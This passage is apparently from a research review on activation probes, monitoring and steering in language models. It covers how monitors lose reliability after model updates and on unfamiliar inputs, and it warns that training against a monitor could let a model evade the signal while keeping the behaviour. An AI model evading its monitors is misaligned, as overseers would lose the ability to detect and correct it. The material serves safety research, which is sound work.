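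Long answers were harder, and the same kind of probe fell from 0.32 to 0.03 with the mixture, although the fall was smaller when a language model graded the answers. Newly trained probes still worked on each dataset, so the information was present but in a different form. HealthBench was probably an easier test for Obeso and colleagues' probes because it involved the same kinds of long factual answer and error.

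Probes also become less reliable on other kinds of unfamiliar input. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that moving a probe between two sets of financial questions lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes long inputs and multi-turn conversations as difficult for activation probes. In Qwen3-8B, disguised requests weaken the political-sensitivity signal. Ordinary test scores stay high despite this failure, so to find it developers need to hold out whole tasks and formats rather than random questions. They should also run a simple output measure on the same data, since it may work better than the probe there.

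**Another pathway can produce the behaviour.** *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) describes larger models that give wrong answers despite knowing the right ones. A monitor for missing knowledge would likely miss these errors, and a monitor for invented names can miss a false claim that connects two real people. Each monitor may still detect its own condition accurately, so testing it only on that condition won't reveal the errors it misses. A better check is to collect wrong answers by an independent method and count how many the monitor flagged. If the behaviour continues when researchers hold the switch's signal fixed, something else must be able to cause it.

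**Training can change what the signal means.** In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two chat models, updated the models and retested the same probes. Storing the weights at lower precision rarely affected the probes' performance. Fine-tuning with small adapters lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases. Across all updates, drops of this size occurred in 57% of tests of probes for private information, but only 8% of tests of probes related to refusal.

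A small drop in AUROC can hide a larger practical loss. The harmfulness probes lost a median of 0.024 AUROC, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. Retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, which suggests that the signal had mostly moved rather than disappeared. Duan also ran unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map between their activations. In a separate test, this map repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

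The position a monitor reads from also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that post-training barely changed information about a text's authorship at the text itself, but reorganised it at the position where the model forms its answer. In four of six model families, some of that information also became harder to decode at the answer position. A monitor that reads at the text may therefore stay more reliable after a model update.

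A probe can also keep detecting the same condition after training has changed how the model responds to it. A sensitive topic might lead to refusal in one version of a model and propaganda in the next, as in the Qwen models discussed earlier. Retesting the probe on labelled topics would not reveal this change, so developers also need to compare its signal with the new model's behaviour.

Training a model against its own monitor is riskier still, because the model could learn to avoid the signal while keeping the behaviour. Prasad and colleagues rewarded Gemma for corrections and retractions that their probes rated highly, but ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model during training. After training, the probes selected good corrections about as well using the trained model's activations as using the original's. Training lasted only 360 steps, and they say that further optimisation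 could change this result.

### Before or after the answer

An early signal lets a system search for information or send the question to a stronger model before it writes anything. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) measures how much accuracy is lost by detecting hallucinations before the answer instead of after it. The table shows AUROC averaged over the paper's five models, using the best probe for each model before and after the answer.

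| Method | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model how confident it is, before the answer | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Probe before the answer | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Entropy of the answer's token probabilities | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Probe after the answer | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Waiting for the answer helped most on HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, and made almost no difference on Natural Questions. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* reports a similar result for multiple-choice questions, where waiting raised the AUROC of four chat models by an average of only 0.005. A short answer may already be fixed before the model writes it, but a long answer can go wrong at many later points.

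The best layers for predicting errors are also later than the best layers for detecting familiar names, which are about a third of the way up Gemma 2 2B. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports that, before the answer begins, the best layer for predicting errors is at 68% of the depth in Qwen3 0.6B, 69% in the 8B model and 83% in the 32B model. The final layer can do worse than a middle one. In Stacey and colleagues' test on short answers, the final-layer probe's score fell from 0.54 to −0.14 when it was trained only on a different task, while the middle-layer probe's score stayed at 0.35.

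Output probabilities sometimes predict a model's errors better than probes do. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 trivia questions. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability of the answer predicted errors better than the best probe, with an AUROC of 0.752 against 0.671 in Qwen2.5-7B. The probes may have been at a disadvantage because they read one token at a time, and Stacey and colleagues found that averaging over the answer's tokens worked better. Token probabilities are also most informative for short answers, because in a long answer they can be low when there are several ways to phrase a correct fact.

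Reading a model's activations works much better than asking the model for its judgement. Rathmayr and colleagues asked each of their four observer models whether an answer contained anything unsupported and scored the probability of "Yes". This gave an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.73, at least 0.166 below the probe on the same model. Combining a probe with a text-only monitor worked better than either alone. The monitor, a classifier trained to mark unsupported passages, scored 0.864, the best probe scored 0.894, and a weighted average of their outputs scored 0.924.

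## Setting switches to change what a model does

Developers usually change a model's behaviour by writing a new prompt or by training the weights. If a model contains a switch, they could set only its signal, which should start or stop a large computation. In Gemma 2 2B, this would mean adding a vector of 2,304 numbers at a few tokens instead of adjusting 2.6 billion weights. The evidence so far is mixed. Adding a single direction can change a model's output language, but removing one trigger head barely affected refusals.

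### Single neurons that redirect the output

Some single neurons can be used like switches to change what a model does. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu added multiples of one neuron's output vector to the residual stream while the model wrote. Doing this with a neuron in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B made the model answer all 12 English prompts in Chinese, and it worked even when the model was instructed to answer in English. Doing it with a neuron in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B made the model multiply instead of add, so it completed "3+4=" with "3×4=12". For each neuron, Liu also tested ten random neurons from the same layer at comparable strengths, and none had the same effect.

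The arithmetic neuron selects the operation, and the rest of the model still works out the product. But Liu set both neurons artificially, so the experiments don't show that the model relies on either one in normal use. The language neuron also shows that the language is not yet fixed at layer 25. Adding a direction based on Chinese token scores had no effect on this model from layer 24 onwards, but a different vector worked at layer 25.

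The Chinese text started with the first token, while multiplication never appeared within the first six tokens. When Liu stopped adding the vectors partway through, the model mostly went back to addition but usually continued in Chinese. The Chinese already written explains this, because when Liu started the reply in Chinese without changing the neuron, the model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts.

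### The window between a flip and a collapse

Liu measures the dose, g, as the length of the added vector divided by the length of the residual stream. Later layers normalise the stream, so they respond mainly to its direction. The added vector is usually almost perpendicular to the stream, so the two form the short sides of a right triangle, with lengths g and 1. The cosine between the new stream and the added vector is then

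g / √(1 + g²)

This value is 0 without steering and approaches 1 as the added vector outweighs everything else. As the value rises, the behaviour flips at one point and the text degenerates into repetition or nonsense at another, so steering works only if the behaviour flips first.

For the language and arithmetic neurons, the flip happens at about 0.3, which takes a dose of 0.31. In the Qwen and Llama models, text collapsed at average doses of about 1.4 to 1.7. A collapse dose of 1.5 gives a ceiling of 1.5/√(1 + 1.5²) = 0.83, so the window runs from 0.3 to 0.83. In Gemma 3 4B, text collapsed at a dose of only 0.31, which gives a ceiling of 0.31/√(1 + 0.31²) = 0.296. That is just below 0.3, so the window is closed.

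Gemma is fragile because nearly all of its stream's length lies along one dimension. Suppose that dimension has a value of 100 and the others together have a length of 10. Adding a vector of length 31 that points along the others is a dose of only about 0.31, but the vector is three times as long as the part of the stream already in those dimensions.

The closed window in Gemma is less certain than the calculation suggests, because it depends on a gap of 0.004 and on a flip point that Liu measured in other models. Liu did not test a language or arithmetic neuron in Gemma. Some behaviours also flip at much smaller doses. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* reports that the chat version of Gemma 2 2B always put formatting marks around JSON, a structured data format. Adding a vector about 0.6% as long as the stream in layers 20 to 25 removed the marks every time. That vector directly raises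 the score of an opening brace over that of the marks, so it changes the output without going through a switch.

Liu acknowledges that the rule is close to a definition, because coherent control just means that the behaviour flips before the text collapses. The rule is useful only if researchers can predict the doses at which the flip and the collapse happen. They can estimate the collapse dose from the weights, one pass over ordinary text and a correction for the model family, but they still have to find the flip dose by experiment.

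### Finding the right neuron

Researchers often rank neurons by gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in a neuron's activation would affect the output. This method ranked the arithmetic neuron last in a pool of 61 neurons. It placed the language neuron in the bottom few percent of a separate ranking.

A threshold can produce this result. If the effect of a dose is ReLU(dose − 0.3), the gradient is zero at a dose of 0, even though a dose of 1 has an effect of 0.7. Liu's explanation is that these neurons write along directions that barely affect the output until later layers amplify them. Gradients also favour neurons with long output vectors, which reach the collapse point at lower activations. Liu got better results by looking for neurons whose activations differed between contrasting prompts, then testing them at several doses.

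Even so, the searches failed for two of the four harmless behaviours, switching from prose to JSON and from ascending to descending order. For sorting, the best of 1,200 neurons reversed two of 12 lists. Both lists began with their largest number, and many unrelated neurons also reversed them, so the added vectors were probably just disrupting the sort.

To look for a JSON neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, Liu tested 1,200 neurons, about 0.3% of the model's total, by generating text. A second search covered 57,344 neurons but ranked them only by their effect on the first token. Some greatly raised the score of an opening brace, but the best of them produced valid JSON on only one prompt in four. Ranking by the first token would also have missed the arithmetic neuron, which doesn't affect that token. The failure to find a JSON neuron is therefore fairly weak evidence that none exists.

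### Adding a condition from outside

A vector that a developer adds to every prompt also changes the answers that were already fine. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, solved this problem by building a switch around the model. Their method, CAST, computes

h′ = h + f × α × v

where v is the steering vector and α its strength. The gate f is 1 if the alignment between the residual stream and a separate "condition" direction passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 32 layers, the researchers checked the condition at layer 7. The table shows how often three models refused prompts before and after they added a refusal vector with this gate.

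| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Without the gate, the same vector made the models refuse harmless prompts too. The harmless test prompts were everyday instructions from the same dataset as the harmless training examples. Harmless prompts that sound dangerous would be a harder test.

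Lee and colleagues also used the gate to restrict a model to answering one kind of request. In most categories, the gate worked better than a prompt telling the model to refuse everything else. The restriction worked better for hate speech than for legal questions, which are more similar to other requests. Combining rules was less reliable, because a rule that removed refusals for one topic could weaken a rule that added them for another.

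Later methods make the gate more selective. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replaced the yes-or-no gate with a probe that estimates the probability p that a token belongs to unwanted text. The new activation is

(1 − p) × original + p × steered

so a token with a p of 0.1 gets a tenth of the change. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, also select which dimensions to change. They steer a dimension only if it reliably separates wanted from unwanted text and its current value looks more like the unwanted kind.

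Fereidouni and colleagues compared the methods on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, with a fixed limit on how much general ability the model could lose. In the table, DSAS is the method with the probe, and the MMLU columns give the average probability of the right answer on a broad multiple-choice test.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B: toxic | Gemma 3 4B: MMLU | Qwen3 1.7B: toxic | Qwen3 1.7B: MMLU |
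|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 0.586 | 6.42% | 0.539 |
| CAST | 3.70% | 0.570 | 3.56% | 0.550 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 0.569 | 2.12% | 0.546 |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 0.573 | 4.06% | 0.545 |

Combining DSAS with GAPS lowered Gemma's rate to 0.48%. Most of the improvement from GAPS came from checking each dimension's current value. The graded gate was slightly better than the yes-or-no gate in Gemma but worse in Qwen, so it isn't clear that grading helps by itself.

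### Steering away from invented answers

Changing a model's familiarity signal could reduce hallucinations by making the model decline to discuss people it doesn't know, but the results depend heavily on which vector researchers add. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* tested an SAE feature that is active on unrecognised names in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Amplifying it by up to 50 times had no effect on refusals and reduced the number of correct answers by two. Another direction separated real from invented names perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often.

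A mixture of two other directions worked better. One promotes cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", and the other promotes words that typically begin a refusal. Rotating the first by 15 degrees towards the second raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones. The model also gave one fewer correct answer across 55 questions about real things.

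The added vector was the same for every question, so it contained no information about whether a name was real or invented. Suppose answering scores 2 points higher than refusing for an invented name and 10 points higher for a real one. Adding 4 points to the score for refusing makes the model refuse only for the invented name. The distinction comes from the model, as it does with the trained vector that improved the detection of injected thoughts.

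The angle of 15 degrees may not matter much, since the rotated direction produced only one more refusal than the unrotated one on the 20 invented names used to choose the angle. The intervention needed a strength of 15 in Gemma, 5 in a small Qwen model and 1 in a small Llama model, and it had little effect on the larger Gemma 2 9B.

In *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained the steering into the model's weights. They sampled ten answers to each question and called the question "known" if at least seven were right and "unknown" if at least seven were wrong. They found the difference between the two groups' average activations, then trained part of one layer to push activations for known questions further in one direction along that difference and activations for unknown questions further in the other.

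This reduced hallucinations by about 30% to 40% on sets of short factual questions. It did at least as well with 640 training examples as three common kinds of fine-tuning did with 12,800. The loss of correct answers varied. Yang and colleagues report refusals and accuracy on known questions separately, but the two often add up to more than 100%, so accuracy apparently covers only the questions the model tried to answer. Multiplying accuracy by the share of questions attempted gives a rough estimate of how many known questions each model still answered correctly.

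| Training | PopQA | TriviaQA | EntityQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 88% | 81% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66% | 83% | 76% |
| DPO | 71% | 82% | 74% |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 71% | 75% | 71% |
| CASAL | 68% | 88% | 84% |

CASAL did best on two of the three sets, but on PopQA it lost about six percentage points and did worse than DPO. The paper's claim that CASAL does not harm performance on known questions is therefore too strong.

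Steering also can't supply a fact the model lacks. *HACK* (2025) separates hallucinations in which the model has the right answer from those in which it doesn't, and reports that steering corrected only the first kind. When the model lacks the answer, the best outcome is a refusal.

Prompting is the easiest alternative, and the evidence on how it compares is mixed. It did worse than CAST at restricting a model to one topic. But *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) cites AxBench, a benchmark on which simple prompting could beat steering with SAE features. Neither comparison measured how often models invented facts.

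### Strong doses and backup pathways

Che and Li tested how much steering with entity features depends on unnaturally strong signals. They used the published "unknown" feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and counted how often the model gave no substantive answer to questions about unknown entities. Steering from the entity's name to the end of the prompt, with a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector, raised this rate from 33% to 79%.

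They then set the feature only at the name. A value near the top of its natural range changed the rate by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the noise. Raising it to the value reached in the published steering increased the rate by 12 points, about a quarter of the full effect. Most of the published effect therefore seems to require values above the natural range and changes at tokens after the name. This weakens the case that the feature normally triggers refusals by reducing attention to the name.

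A more direct test is to swap the signal's natural values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Copying the "unknown" value into a question about a known entity should make the model decline, and copying the "known" value into a question about an unknown entity should make it answer. In a third test, Che and Li changed the signal in one layer and restored it in a later one. The table shows each effect as a fraction, where 1 is the full effect and a dash means they did not run the test.

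| Signal | Copied in | Replaced | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | – |
| "Known" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | – |
| Familiarity direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Familiarity direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 features for singular and plural, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The effects of the two single features are too small to distinguish from zero. The results for the grammar features show that the tests can detect a signal the model uses. The familiarity directions, which Che and Li built from average differences between known and unknown entities, do better than the single features, but not consistently.

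In Llama, copying in the familiarity direction is nearly enough to make the model decline, but replacing it has little effect. One would expect this if other pathways carry the same information. Earlier studies cited by Che and Li found that later components can compensate for removed attention heads. But if any one pathway were enough, restoring this direction should have recovered most of the effect, and it recovered only 26%. In Gemma, the direction seems to be necessary but not enough without other signals.

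Backup pathways make it easier for a developer to turn a behaviour on than off. Che and Li also tested a refusal direction like the one Arditi and colleagues found. Setting it to zero at one layer and token lowered refusals by 5 percentage points. Removing it from every layer and position, which blocks more of the backups, lowered them by 45 points.

### Changes inside the model and changes in its text

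One intervention can set a signal more precisely than another and still have less effect on behaviour. Che and Li wrote the 147 grammar features into Pythia 70M in two ways. The method that matched the requested feature values far more precisely had a copied-in effect of 0.80 and a restored effect of 0.56, compared with 0.95 and 0.88 for the other. Later layers read the residual stream, not the SAE's description of it, so two edits that produce the same SAE feature values can have different effects on the model.

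Tests on generated text can also mislead. When Liu changed the language neuron's activation by a very large amount, the model produced repetitive Chinese, which would pass a test that only counted Chinese characters. Liu therefore required the text to be varied enough to be coherent before treating the language switch as successful.

A model that gives coherent, correct answers after steering may still have changed in other ways. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models with five methods and measured behaviours they had not meant to change. Steering against hallucinations helped only modestly and inconsistently, yet it moved the models' political answers by as much as 25 percentage points to the right or 28 to the left, depending on the model. Across all the interventions, scores for social behaviours, such as not flattering the user, fell by as much as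 76 points.

Testing every behaviour after every intervention takes a lot of computation. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes a broader screen that reads 67 behaviours in three models from activations four or five layers after the steering. This could help developers choose which behaviours to test first, but a change in those activations may not affect the text the model produces.
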